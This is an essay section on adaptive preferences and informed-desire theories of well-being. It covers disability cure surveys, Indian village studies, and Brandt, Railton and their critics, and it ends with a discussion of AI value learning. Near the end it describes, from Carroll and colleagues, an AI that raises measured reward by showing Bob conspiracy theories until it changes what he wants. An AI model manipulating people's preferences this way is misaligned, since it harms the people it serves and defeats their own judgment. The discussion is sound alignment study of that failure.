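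If the result holds, it might explain the earlier survey without assuming that anyone misremembered or deceived themselves. Many former patients had presumably lived with a colostomy while waiting to be rid of it. They could be right that it was miserable for them but still overestimate how bad it is for people who know theirs is permanent.

Testing whether a person really likes her life by offering her a way out may change how much she likes it. The prospect of getting an option back can make people less content with what they have, as it did for Gilbert and Ebert's students, who liked their photographs less when they could still exchange them.

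### Whether disabled people want a cure

When no cure exists, researchers can still ask people what they would give up for one. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, report that colostomy patients had moods similar to other people's. Yet when asked to imagine having 120 months to live, the median patient would have given up 18 of them to live the rest with normal bowel function. This values life with a colostomy at 85% of life with normal bowel function (102 ÷ 120). In a much earlier study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

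These patients would fail the test, because they would take the missing option and give up a lot for it. But their answers don't show that their good moods were false. Loewenstein and Ubel think that people care about things their moods don't reflect, such as meaning and the range of activities open to them. A man may enjoy his days on dialysis and still want to be able to travel for a month.

Patients may also want a cure partly because they expect too much from it. The dialysis patients, for example, overestimated how happy they would have been in good health. But a failure to think about adaptation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Ubel's group had found that people expected a better life with a disability after thinking about how their feelings had faded in the past. When the researchers repeated the exercise with paraplegia, colostomy, amputation and chronic pain, it did not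 significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid the condition.

Other disabled people, a sizable proportion according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are ambivalent or reluctant about being cured. Their answer can depend on what the treatment would change. Most people with achondroplasia, a genetic condition that causes short stature, would probably welcome a cure for the narrowing of the spine that often accompanies it, but many would probably decline hormones to make them taller. Many autistic people would likewise welcome a cure for epilepsy but oppose therapy meant to make their behaviour look normal. A survey with only the question "Would you take a cure?" would combine these attitudes into a single answer.

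A refusal is also hard to interpret because people may refuse an option to avoid the disruption it would bring. According to the encyclopedia, losing a disability can be highly disruptive, just as acquiring one can. A man who has been blind for forty years has built his work, home and friendships around not seeing. If he refuses an operation that would give him sight, he may think blindness is as good as sight, or he may think sight would be better but not worth starting again for at sixty.

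### Jobs and women leaders in Indian villages

Two studies in India avoid some of these problems by comparing villages with and without a change in young women's options, or in what the women believed their options were.

Jensen (2012), in *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?*, studied 160 villages some distance from Delhi. He randomly chose 80 to receive visits from recruiters for call centres and other outsourcing firms. The jobs paid about twice what people with similar schooling could earn elsewhere, but hardly anyone in the villages knew about them because the industry was so new. For three years the recruiters explained the work, held practice interviews and helped women apply. The results below are for women who were 18 to 24 at the end of the three years.

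| Outcome | Villages without recruiters | Difference in villages with recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Had an outsourcing job | 0.4% | +4.6 points |
| Worked for pay away from home | 21% | +2.4 points |
| Had married | 71% | −5.1 points |
| Had had a child | 43% | −5.7 points |
| Number of children wanted | 3.0 | −0.35 |
| Expected to work after marriage, before children | 19% | +10 points |
| Expected to work while their children were young | 4.5% | +2.9 points (not significant) |

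Most women's lives did not change, but only about 28% had enough schooling to qualify for the jobs. If all the new jobs went to these women, about one in six of them got one because of the recruiters. The share of women who expected to work after marriage rose by more than the share who got outsourcing jobs, which suggests that hearing about the jobs was enough to change some women's plans. The estimate for work after marriage is less certain than most of the others because only 360 women answered that question, while more than 1,200 answered the one about how many children they wanted.

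Jensen explains the results mainly by the pay women give up when they have children. A woman with no prospect of a good wage gives up little by having a third child, but once she could earn a salary in Delhi, the same child would cost her years of pay. So she may want fewer children even if she likes children and work exactly as much as before. The results therefore don't show that these women had wanted large families and no career only because they had no alternative. As with Pettigrew's man in the strict religious community, we have seen them choose between different bundles, and we can't tell from that whether their underlying tastes have changed.

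Jensen's data can't show whether a later marriage reflected the wishes of the woman, her parents or both. What the women said they wanted is therefore better evidence of their own preferences than when they married.

One preference, the expectation of staying at home while children were young, hardly changed. These women may have learned to value this from the mothers around them, but we can learn little from the persistence of their plans, because nobody had really offered them paid work while they were raising small children. The recruiters said that most of the firms preferred young, unmarried women, and few women in these villages worked for pay when their children were small.

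Girls may also limit their hopes to what they have seen women do. In 1993, India began reserving the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used 8,453 surveys of parents and of adolescents aged 11 to 15 in 495 villages. Parents generally had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters, and boys had higher ambitions than girls. In villages where women had led the council for two election cycles, the gender gap in ambitions was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents.

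The girls' lives had changed too. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and publicises trials of anti-poverty policies, boys in villages that had never had a reserved seat were 6% more likely than girls to attend school, and girls spent 79 more minutes a day on chores. After two cycles of women leaders, the schooling gap had closed and the chore gap was 18 minutes smaller.

Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job prospects had improved, which makes it less likely that the girls were just responding to better wages. They concluded that the leaders mostly served as role models. The girls had also lived under women leaders for much of their childhood, so the study is about as close as we can get to seeing what people would want if an option had seemed open from the start.

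These results support Khader's expectation that some harmful preferences will change under better conditions. The girls may have adapted again, this time to a village with a woman in charge. Even so, their new ambitions are better evidence of what suits them than their old ones were, because girls who can picture both an early marriage and a career can compare the two. The new ambitions could still be mistaken, since a village leader may make public life look more rewarding than it is. The studies also provide much more evidence about what young women wanted than about whether their lives went better.

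### Why people keep a preference or drop it

When the missing option becomes available, people's preferences may persist or change. Either result can follow from a preference they learned or from one that only adapted to circumstances.

| | The preference persists | The preference reverses |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned** | The chemist who missed out on Paris gets a second offer, and stays in her small town because she has come to value knowing her students. | A man without a television has learned to love evenings of conversation. His son gives him a set, and he watches it every night. |
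| **Adapted** | The law forbids a woman to drive until she is sixty, and she decides that she prefers the bus. When the law changes, she keeps taking the bus because driving lessons frighten her. | An applicant swears she would never work for the firm that rejected her, and accepts as soon as it offers her a job. |

Elster's account works best for the chemist and the applicant. The woman on the bus is a problem for it because decades without a car have given her habits and skills suited to taking the bus. She knows the timetable, lives near a stop and has never learned to judge a gap in traffic. Her preference can therefore outlast the law that produced it, even if she would have loved driving at twenty.

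The man with the television shows the opposite problem. He knows from long experience what is good about conversation, and he may think his evenings were better before. But turning on the television is easier than starting a conversation. If we judged by his behaviour, we would wrongly conclude that he had liked talking only because there was nothing to watch.

Some invented numbers show how much these errors matter. In a group of 100 people, half have learned preferences and half have adapted ones. When the missing option becomes available, 40 of the 50 learned preferences persist, as do 25 of the 50 adapted ones. Of the 65 people who keep their old preference, 40, or about 62%, had learned it. That is only modestly above the initial 50%, so persistence is weak evidence that a preference was learned. If changing were easier, perhaps only 10 of the adapted preferences would persist. Then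 40 of the 50 people who kept their preference, or 80%, would have learned it.

The costs of changing can also make it reasonable to refuse something better. If an option would add g to a person's well-being each year for n years, and switching to it costs c, then switching pays only if

g × n > c.

Suppose that being able to read is worth 1 unit a year to the labourer, and that the effort and embarrassment of learning would outweigh any benefit below 25 units. With sixty years ahead of him, he would gain 60 units, so learning would be well worth it. At fifty, with perhaps twenty years left, he would gain only 20. He could therefore be right to refuse the class at fifty, but we would be wrong to infer that reading was never worth much to him.

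A fairer test would therefore make changing easier, give people time to get past the awkward beginning, and let them go back. The woman on the bus could have free lessons with a patient teacher and keep her bus pass. If she returns to the bus after six months of confident driving, we have much better reason to believe she prefers it. But the photography experiment and the study of colostomy patients both suggest that people settle less happily into something they can still get out of. A trial could end before someone has learned to like the new option, or stay open so long that she doesn't settle into either one.

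### The labourer and the paralysed woman

The council can run a fairly good version of the test for the labourer. His granddaughter could teach him at home for a month, using letters from people he knows, so that he doesn't have to sit in a classroom with a teacher half his age. He can't unlearn reading afterwards, but the council can see whether he chooses to read. He was wrong about what he would enjoy if he is soon reading the newspaper every morning, and right if he never reads anything but bills.

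If he refuses even the month at home, we can't tell from his refusal whether the village needs a school, because his granddaughter's generation would give up much less to attend and have far longer to benefit. Asking the people in the next village who did go to school would be more useful.

We can't test the paralysed woman's preference this way unless a cure arrives. She says that she values her life as it is and that she would not trade it, and a cure would directly test only the second claim. If she accepted it, she would have been wrong about what she would choose, but she could still have been right that her life was good. The colostomy patients, similarly, were in good spirits but would have given up 18 months of life to be rid of the bag. If she refused, we would need to know whether the surgery, the months of rehabilitation or the loss of a life she had built had put her off.

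Without a cure, we can only use substitutes. We can ask what she would do if one existed, but she won't have to act on her answer, and she may be giving it partly because she knows her injury is permanent. We can ask people who recovered from temporary paralysis, but they may misremember it, or may never have settled into it as she has. Offering her false hope to see how she reacts would be cruel, and might destroy the contentment we were trying to measure.

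Nobody can give her this test, and that doesn't count against her. But we can restore some of the smaller things she lost with the use of her legs. If the town hall gets a ramp and she starts going to every meeting, or a hand-operated bicycle lets her return to the hills and she loves it, she still wants some of what she lost. If she tries the bicycle and goes back to swimming, she still prefers swimming when she has a real alternative. Neither result would show whether she would choose to walk if she could.

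## What a fully informed person would want: Brandt's test and its critics

Full-information accounts hold that a person's good is what that person would want if fully and vividly informed. They are a hypothetical version of the option-restoration test, since nobody can try out every life they have missed.

The philosopher Richard Brandt developed the most detailed version of this test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to criticise desires using only facts and logic, without assuming in advance which things are good. A desire can't be true or false, but a person may have it only because they have never faced certain facts. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt proposed replacing philosophers' talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

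### Exposing a desire to the facts

Brandt calls his procedure cognitive psychotherapy, although it doesn't need a therapist. A person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive.

The information in Brandt's test includes the science of the person's day and whatever else the public evidence supports. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect what the person wants. A smoker applying the test would picture a cancer ward rather than recite a statistic, and would do so many times, especially when reaching for a cigarette. Brandt rules out rewards, punishments, evaluative language, artificial relaxation and the influence of prestigious people, because any of these could bring in someone else's values.

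Facts can clearly change a desire for something as a means. If I want a drug only because I think it will cure me, I will stop wanting it when I learn that it won't. Brandt was mainly interested in things people want for their own sake, and he used the psychology of conditioning to explain how facts could change those desires too. People come to like a thing because pleasant experiences have accompanied it, and the liking spreads to similar things.

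In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper describes three ways to reverse this conditioning. In counterconditioning, an unpleasant experience replaces the pleasant one. In inhibition, the pleasant experience stops and the liking fades. In discrimination, which matters most for Brandt's argument, the person keeps noticing how the thing differs from whatever first made it attractive or frightening. For example, an adult whose parents punished play may dislike relaxing. Repeatedly noticing that nobody punishes it now should weaken the dislike.

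The method could discredit too much, since nearly everything we like has some accidental association behind it. Brandt saw that a love of Christmas carols, or even affection for one's mother, might conceivably weaken if one thought hard enough about its origins. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only so far as repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper objects that what "would actually" happen is just as hypothetical as what conceivably could. This seems too harsh, because a window that would break if a ball hit it is different from one that only conceivably could, even if nobody throws a ball. But without going through the procedure, we will often be guessing which desires would survive it.

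Brandt's answer also means that a desire can pass his test because it is too deeply rooted to change. He accepted that some desires learned firmly in early childhood might resist any amount of reflection, and he classed them as rational. Sennett points out that this would include the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing family, job and friends. Adaptive preferences can pass for the same reason, and the earlier and more thoroughly a society teaches a girl to want little, the more likely her modest wants are to pass.

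### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt identified four common ways in which a desire can be mistaken. The examples are mostly Piper's:

- **False belief.** Someone wants to become a stockbroker to please parents who would much rather their child were happy.
- **Borrowing from other people or advertising.** Someone dislikes the idea of a low-prestige job that they would find satisfying.
- **Untypical examples.** Someone whom a dog once bit avoids all dogs.
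- **Early deprivation.** Someone who grew up poor can never have enough money, or a neglected child becomes an adult who craves fame.

Early deprivation here has the opposite effect to sour grapes, since the deprived child goes on wanting more long after getting enough. Brandt expected reflection on the cause to weaken such a desire. Piper doubts that it always would, because a rich man who thinks about his poor childhood may congratulate himself and want to be even richer.

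This is awkward in the labourer's case. A lifelong wish for land he can't afford would count in his favour on Elster's checks. But Brandt's test might discount that wish, because a childhood among landless people could have exaggerated it, and still leave his indifference to reading intact.

### The labourer's indifference

Suppose the labourer goes through the whole procedure. He learns that men of his age can learn to read, that his employer has been cheating him on written accounts, and that his neighbours enjoy the newspaper. He pictures all this vividly every evening for a month.

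Some of his attitudes might change. If he had thought that only children could learn, he now knows that adults can too. If he hated the idea of a classroom because he once saw a schoolmaster beat a boy, he can remind himself that the evening class is nothing like that. If other people taught him that books aren't for men like him, he may notice that nothing in his own experience supported that belief. He will probably also want to be able to check his wages.

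But he may want this only for the money. According to Brandt's own psychology, people come to like things through pleasant experiences with them, and the labourer has had none with reading. He can know that his neighbours enjoy it without feeling any of their enjoyment. Extinction weakens desires, and he may have no desire here to weaken. His indifference could survive because learning the facts created no new desire in him.

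Learning facts can sometimes create a desire. Someone who loves hearing stories may start to want a book of them once he imagines having one. He comes to want the book because he connects reading with something he already enjoys, so learning facts will create the fewest new desires in people whose circumstances have left them with little to enjoy.

It is also unclear what we can conclude when a desire survives the procedure. When Brandt calls a desire rational, he means only that it is not irrational. Sennett suggests instead that a desire could be irrational if the procedure would change it, rational if the procedure would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the procedure would have no effect. If we extend this to the lack of a desire, the labourer's indifference is non-rational. This seems a better description, because his remaining indifferent after learning the facts doesn't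 confirm that reading would do him no good.

### Railton's informed adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses an imaginary adviser instead of a course of reflection. Take a person, A, and add complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, along with faultless reasoning about means and ends. Call the result A+. Then

X is good for A if A+ would want A to want X, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's place.

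Asking what A+ wants for himself would not work. He has no use for more information, for instance, because he already has all of it, but A may need it badly.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. In Railton's view, the facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the liquids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's preference only reflects those facts.

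The relevant facts include the new tastes a person could acquire, so Railton's version is more useful than Brandt's for the labourer. Labourer-Plus could know that the labourer would love reading after six hard months, even if no description would make the labourer want to start. Labourer-Plus could also weigh the drawbacks, and might advise him to take lessons at age seven but not at fifty.

Railton also describes how people discover their interests without an adviser. Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better. After a few more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill, though he may never understand why. But Railton warns that people can live a normal life without the experiences that would correct their wants, and that they can learn from their culture to want things that are bad for them. The labourer lacks such corrective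 experiences because no alternatives have been available to try.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, asks what standard the adviser, A+, should use. A+ could know everything and still be unkind, and if he wanted leisure for himself and hard work for A, we would conclude that he was perverse, not that hard work was good for A. We could require A+ to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for A, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Railton's partial answer is that A+ must imagine being in A's place, and so would have to do the hard work himself. But A+ still needs likes and dislikes to judge the work by, and it matters a great deal where he gets them.

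### Whether anyone could be fully informed

David Velleman objected in 1988 that the way we represent facts can change how they affect people's desires. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid representation, but there may be no single best one. We could inform someone about paralysis with a film of a woman stuck at the bottom of the stairs, or with her diary of an ordinary day. Both could be accurate and vivid, but the film would probably make paralysis seem much worse.

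A defender of Brandt's test could ask the person to consider every representation of the facts, but the order and emphasis might still affect the result. If we choose the order and emphasis that lead to sensible desires, we are relying on a prior view of which desires are sensible. Experiments on affective forecasting suggest that such effects are real, since people's predictions about a disability depend on what they have just been thinking about.

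David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single mind could have the knowledge these theories require. To compare two lives fairly, a fully informed person has to know what each is like for the one living it. That knowledge could come from reports or from experience, and Sobel finds problems with both.

Reports may not convey what a very different life is like. A man who has never enjoyed solitude could read a hermit's description of it and still have no idea what the hermit enjoys. The labourer has the same difficulty, since he would only be hearing about reading.

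If A+ instead lived each life in turn and remembered them all, the earlier lives would prevent him from having some of the experiences in later ones. After many first kisses, he could no longer find out what a first kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone. Sobel also mentions an Amish woman who doesn't know what other ways of life her society offers. Once A+ has lived those other lives, he can't experience hers as she does. This example is the most relevant to adaptive preferences, because her contentment may depend on not knowing the alternatives.

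To avoid this, A+ could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end. He would then remember loving things from conflicting points of view, but remembering that he found prayer absorbing is not the same as finding it absorbing. The former colostomy patients may have misremembered a life they had actually lived, which suggests how hard it would be for A+ to judge lives from memory.

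A+ could try to combine the judgments he made in each life. Suppose he has lived as a monk and as a politician, and rated both lives from inside each:

| | Monk's life | Politician's life |
|---|---|---|
| Rating while a monk | 9 | 3 |
| Rating while a politician | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |

The monk's life has the higher total. But if the politician merely uses smaller numbers for the same strength of feeling, we should perhaps double his ratings from 4 and 8 to 8 and 16. The politician's life then has the higher total, 19 to 17. It isn't obvious that A+ could work out which scale to use from full information about both lives.

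### Facts as causes

Don Loeb (1995) largely agrees with Sobel, but argues that causal accounts like Brandt's lose what made being informed attractive. We trust informed desires because we hope the person wants the thing in light of what it is like, but Brandt requires only that thinking about the facts would cause the desire to survive, fade or appear.

A woman who loves dancing with her husband might lose all interest if she kept vividly picturing the bacteria on his hands. Her picture would be accurate, but she wouldn't have discovered anything wrong with dancing.

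Brandt's procedure might even produce adaptation. If the labourer thinks every evening about how few men like him have ever owned land, and how much pain his longing has caused him, the longing may fade. Every fact he thought about could be correct. But he would have stopped wanting land after learning that it is hard to get, without finding any reason to think it isn't worth having.

Loeb also worries about how much information the test should include. If only the science of the person's own day counts, what is good for people depends implausibly on the state of research. If all information counts, learning enough could take many lifetimes.

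### Asking for less

The writer Gwern replies in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, that Sobel demands a judge who never makes mistakes. Gwern thinks this standard is too high because every moral theory can face cases where someone applying it would go wrong. Gwern discusses the problem because coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI, also appeals to what people would want if they knew more.

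Gwern's reply works if we use an informed person's judgment as evidence of what is good. It works less well for a theory in which that judgment determines what is good, because the judge then has no separate fact to get wrong. One reader of the post suggested accepting some indeterminacy instead. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better, just as no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. This is reasonable for a choice between two good careers, but much harder to accept when deciding whether to build a village school.

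Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that well-being consists in satisfying the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgment, rather than ideal preferences. How much information they need can vary with the choice. Similarly, Norlin (1995) suggests that "full information" could mean all that a person is capable of knowing.

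These modest versions don't require anyone to live incompatible lives. For the labourer, enough information might just mean a month of reading his own letters. But if the standard is what he can know with his present abilities and imagination, deprivation may lower it, because his preference counts as informed more easily when he can picture less.

### Whether to listen to the adviser

Connie Rosati (1995) argues that even if A+, the fully informed version of A, could exist, A might have no reason to listen to him. Norlin describes a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her informed self would need empathy that she lacks in order to understand how this makes them feel. That self may therefore want her to stop, but she sees no more reason to obey than someone who hates chocolate has to order a dessert recommended by an imaginary self who loves it.

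Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could have a stable personality. Fully appreciating both a life of sympathy for others and a life of complete insensitivity may take two very different kinds of person. Someone who could become either at will might have no character left on which to base a preference for one life over the other.

Shemmer illustrates the problem of authority with an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. It is hard to see why this self's taste for theorems should matter to the labourer. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a similar point about David, who may have no feeling for music now. A fully informed David might love music, but Zhuang doubts that this makes going to a music festival tonight good for the actual David.

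Sobel, himself a critic of full information, suggests in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) why we shouldn't take that criticism too far. If I have never tasted pineapple but would love it, eating some could benefit me even though I don't want any now. There is nothing alien about a parent's advice to try something because you might like it.

It therefore matters whether the adviser is predicting what A would enjoy or expressing tastes that A couldn't acquire. The labourer has a good reason to listen if Labourer-Plus tells him that he would soon look forward to reading his sister's letters, but not if Labourer-Plus only says that he enjoys theorems.

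Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati differently, arguing that people are already motivated in part by their ideals about what kind of person to be. If the woman who criticises her friends also wants to be kind, she has a reason of her own to care about her adviser's empathy. But this doesn't help if a person's ideals are themselves the result of adaptation.

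### When the sense of self is damaged

Susan Babbitt argues that oppression can harm a person by leaving her without a sense of self that would support a full idea of her own flourishing, so that even complete information and good reasoning don't make her want it.

We could tell the obedient wife in Friedman's example that other couples share the housework, that many wives are happier for it, and that her father taught her obedience for his own convenience. She could believe all this and still conclude only that other women are luckier or less dutiful than she is. Babbitt thinks she may need experiences that change how she sees herself before she can understand what the facts mean for her.

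The case of the women in Andhra Pradesh who began to demand clean water could support either side. Baber thinks they only needed to learn that protest might work, but Babbitt could reply that the government programme also changed what they thought they deserved. The programme both gave them information and brought them together to discuss their situation, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

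The philosopher Anita Superson agrees that the usual tests don't exclude such desires. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), she adds the requirement that the person appreciate her equal worth. The obedient wife would then fail the test, because she thinks her own wishes matter less than her husband's. This requirement assumes much less than Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities, but it is still a moral assumption, so adding it means giving up Brandt's hope of criticising desires with facts and logic alone.

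Railton could say that the wife's adviser would know exactly what she would be like after the experiences Babbitt has in mind. But knowing this isn't enough to make the adviser recommend them. If we start with the wife as she is and add only facts, Wife-Plus may foresee her independent self in perfect detail and be horrified, whereas an adviser made by adding the same facts to the independent self will probably want the wife to change.

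### What information corrects and what it leaves alone

Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good for us should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. We fix a watch so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the right time, we would have no such reason to fix it.

Sobel replies that there is something independent to get right, namely what each option is like. Organisers of a careful ice-cream tasting can have the tasters clear their palates between flavours without first deciding which flavour the tasters should like. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for the thing as it is.

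This reply also explains which adaptive preferences full information can correct, namely those that depend on false beliefs. The fox would learn that the grapes are sweet, and the labourer would have an accurate expectation of reading instead of a gloomy one. If the paralysed woman overrates her old life, full information would correct that too, and she would have even less reason to trade.

But a fully informed person still judges by the standards she already had, unless the new information happens to change them. The wife judges marriage by how well she obeys. The villagers with a school and those without one might also learn everything about both lives and still disagree, because the two groups have come to care about different things.

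One way to check for inherited adaptation is to imagine several advisers, each based on a different version of the same person. One could be based on the labourer as he is, and another on the man he would have been if he had gone to school. If both would want the actual labourer to take the lessons, the answer doesn't depend on his lack of schooling. If they disagree, more facts won't settle it, and we have to decide which adviser is the better judge of his life.

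## How an AI that learns values could tell learning from adaptation

Nobody can build Labourer-Plus, but engineers do build value learners, which are AI systems that try to infer what people value from their choices, statements or feedback and then act on what they infer. A value learner might know the labourer only from a record of how he spends his evenings.

### What a choice reveals

Many value learners represent what a person wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes more. Nobody can observe this function directly, so the system starts with several candidates and works out how probable each would make the person's behaviour. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what they like best but sometimes slip. If C is the option set, someone with reward function r chooses option c with

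probability = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × r(x)) for every option x in C.

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The system then uses Bayes' rule to shift its confidence towards the reward functions that made the actual choice more probable.

Because the sum covers every option in the set, the same choice can reveal a great deal or nothing, depending on what the other options are. Suppose the labourer, who can't read, spends an evening with the radio, and the system considers two candidates. On one he likes the radio better than a newspaper by 2 units, and on the other he likes the newspaper better by 2. With β = 1 and both options open, he would choose the radio 88% of the time on the first candidate and 12% on the second. If the system assumed both were open and started from even odds, it would be 88% confident after one evening that he prefers the radio,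 and over 99% confident after three. But the newspaper was never open to him, so he would have chosen the radio whichever candidate was true, and the odds should still be even after three evenings.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

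To measure how much harm such mistakes do, they simulated people demonstrating routes across a grid with lava in it. A robot inferred from each route how much the person minded lava and delay, then planned its own route. For every type of mistake they tested, the median loss from assuming the wrong set of options was zero. Losses were larger when the robot wrongly thought the person could have taken the best route. In those cases, the loss averaged 0.23 units of reward if the robot's list included every route the person really could take, and 2.06 if it left some out. In the worst cases, the person had picked the less bad of two terrible routes, but that route was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person wanted as much lava and delay as possible.

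Something similar could happen with Vasanti, who stayed with a violent husband because she expected to be destitute without him. A system that assumed she could have gone home to her family, and had no information about her fear of homelessness, would infer that she liked the marriage.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that, when in doubt, a system should assume a person had more options rather than fewer, since this makes the worst mistakes less likely. That is good advice when the person had the best option, but deprived people often didn't. If a system wrongly lists reading among the labourer's options, it will treat reading as something he turned down. Their other suggestion, to check with the person which options they had, is safer, though people can only report the options they know about.

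Even a correct option set solves only part of the problem. If the labourer has truly lost interest in reading, the system may infer his preference perfectly, but the lack of a school will still have produced that preference.

### Looking behind preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives adaptive preferences as one of three reasons not to align AI with revealed preferences, those shown by people's behaviour. The other two are that people also want things that harm them, and that some want to control or hurt others. Gabriel follows Sen on adaptation, and warns that an AI that responds to deprived people's preferences could be acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

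Gabriel considers informed preferences instead, but someone would have to filter what people actually want, and the objections to idealization that Sobel and others raised would apply. Another possible target is well-being. Gabriel thinks people disagree about it relatively little, since most accept that health, education, autonomy and relationships matter. Aiming at well-being would help with the labourer, but like Nussbaum's list it could lead a system to discount the paralysed woman's opinion of her own life. In the end, Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

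Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct it from their reasons and values, and without information about these, a system can't predict how the preference would carry over to a new situation. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by various standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as possible, and then decides.

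Each stage corresponds to a different explanation of why a woman eats last. She may misjudge how much food she needs (evaluation), give her own hunger no weight compared with her husband's (weighing), or do neither but eat little because her mother-in-law is watching (decision). A record of her meals would look the same in all three cases.

A system that asks for reasons could distinguish some of these cases, much as Bovens proposed doing by asking about neighbouring choices. It would have more trouble with the obedient wife, whose reasons have adapted along with her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate these standards. People who have learned to ask for little may negotiate badly, which is also a problem for Sen's reliance on public discussion.

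This criticism doesn't seem to have changed the field much. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In the essay's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. The AI would extend this reasoning to what people would want if they had also "grown up farther together", and act where those wishes agreed.

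Knowing more would correct the fox's belief about the grapes, but the other conditions could still reflect adaptation. The obedient wife wishes she were more obedient, so making her more the person she wishes she were would make things worse. Yudkowsky also says the AI should count only the desires that people would want it to count, and she would happily have it ignore her dislike of washing the dishes. Growing up farther together might introduce her to women who live differently, or it might expose her to more of the pressure that formed her.

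The way the AI would combine people's wishes creates another problem, because it would give more weight to wishes held with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Someone who has learned to live with little may have only a faint wish for more, while the people who benefit from how little she asks for may feel strongly that she should stay as she is.

Under Yudkowsky's safeguards, the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it should leave options open where it can't predict what people would decide. It should stop if people's wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable. But a thoroughly adapted person's wishes may be consistent and easy to predict, so nothing about them would make the AI hesitate.

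The villagers who come to prefer whatever the government decides about their school pose a different problem, because what they will want depends on what the AI does. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem, in which the AI's conclusions would help shape the future it was trying to consult. His essay leaves open how to keep this from becoming circular.

### When the AI can change what people want

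Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) build their model around this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, the world has a state and the person has a cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how they judge things. The AI's action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so a person may judge the same event differently after their cognitive state changes.

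In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state Bob would hate this, and the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. No course of action is best by the standards of both Bobs. The villagers' preferences have the same structure, with the school in place of the conspiracy theories.

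Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean for an AI to serve such a person well.

| Notion | Which preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please. |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards. |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | The AI may lock them in, or satisfy them in a way that leaves the person miserable. |
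| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on them, and may still influence people badly. |
| Constrained real-time | Those of each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | The AI may be unable to do much at all. |
| Myopic | Those of the present moment, with no thought for later | Some influence works in one step, as with clickbait, and the AI is less capable. |
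| Privileged | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse. |
| Unambiguously desirable | All those the person could come to have | The AI may act only if none of them would rate the result below inaction, which often rules out everything. |

They class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged notion. The initial notion fails less obviously than the others. Their example, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

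The examples are tiny, so they prove that each failure is possible but not that it is common. Carroll and colleagues also observe that people help one another acceptably without solving this problem, and hope AI assistants could do the same.

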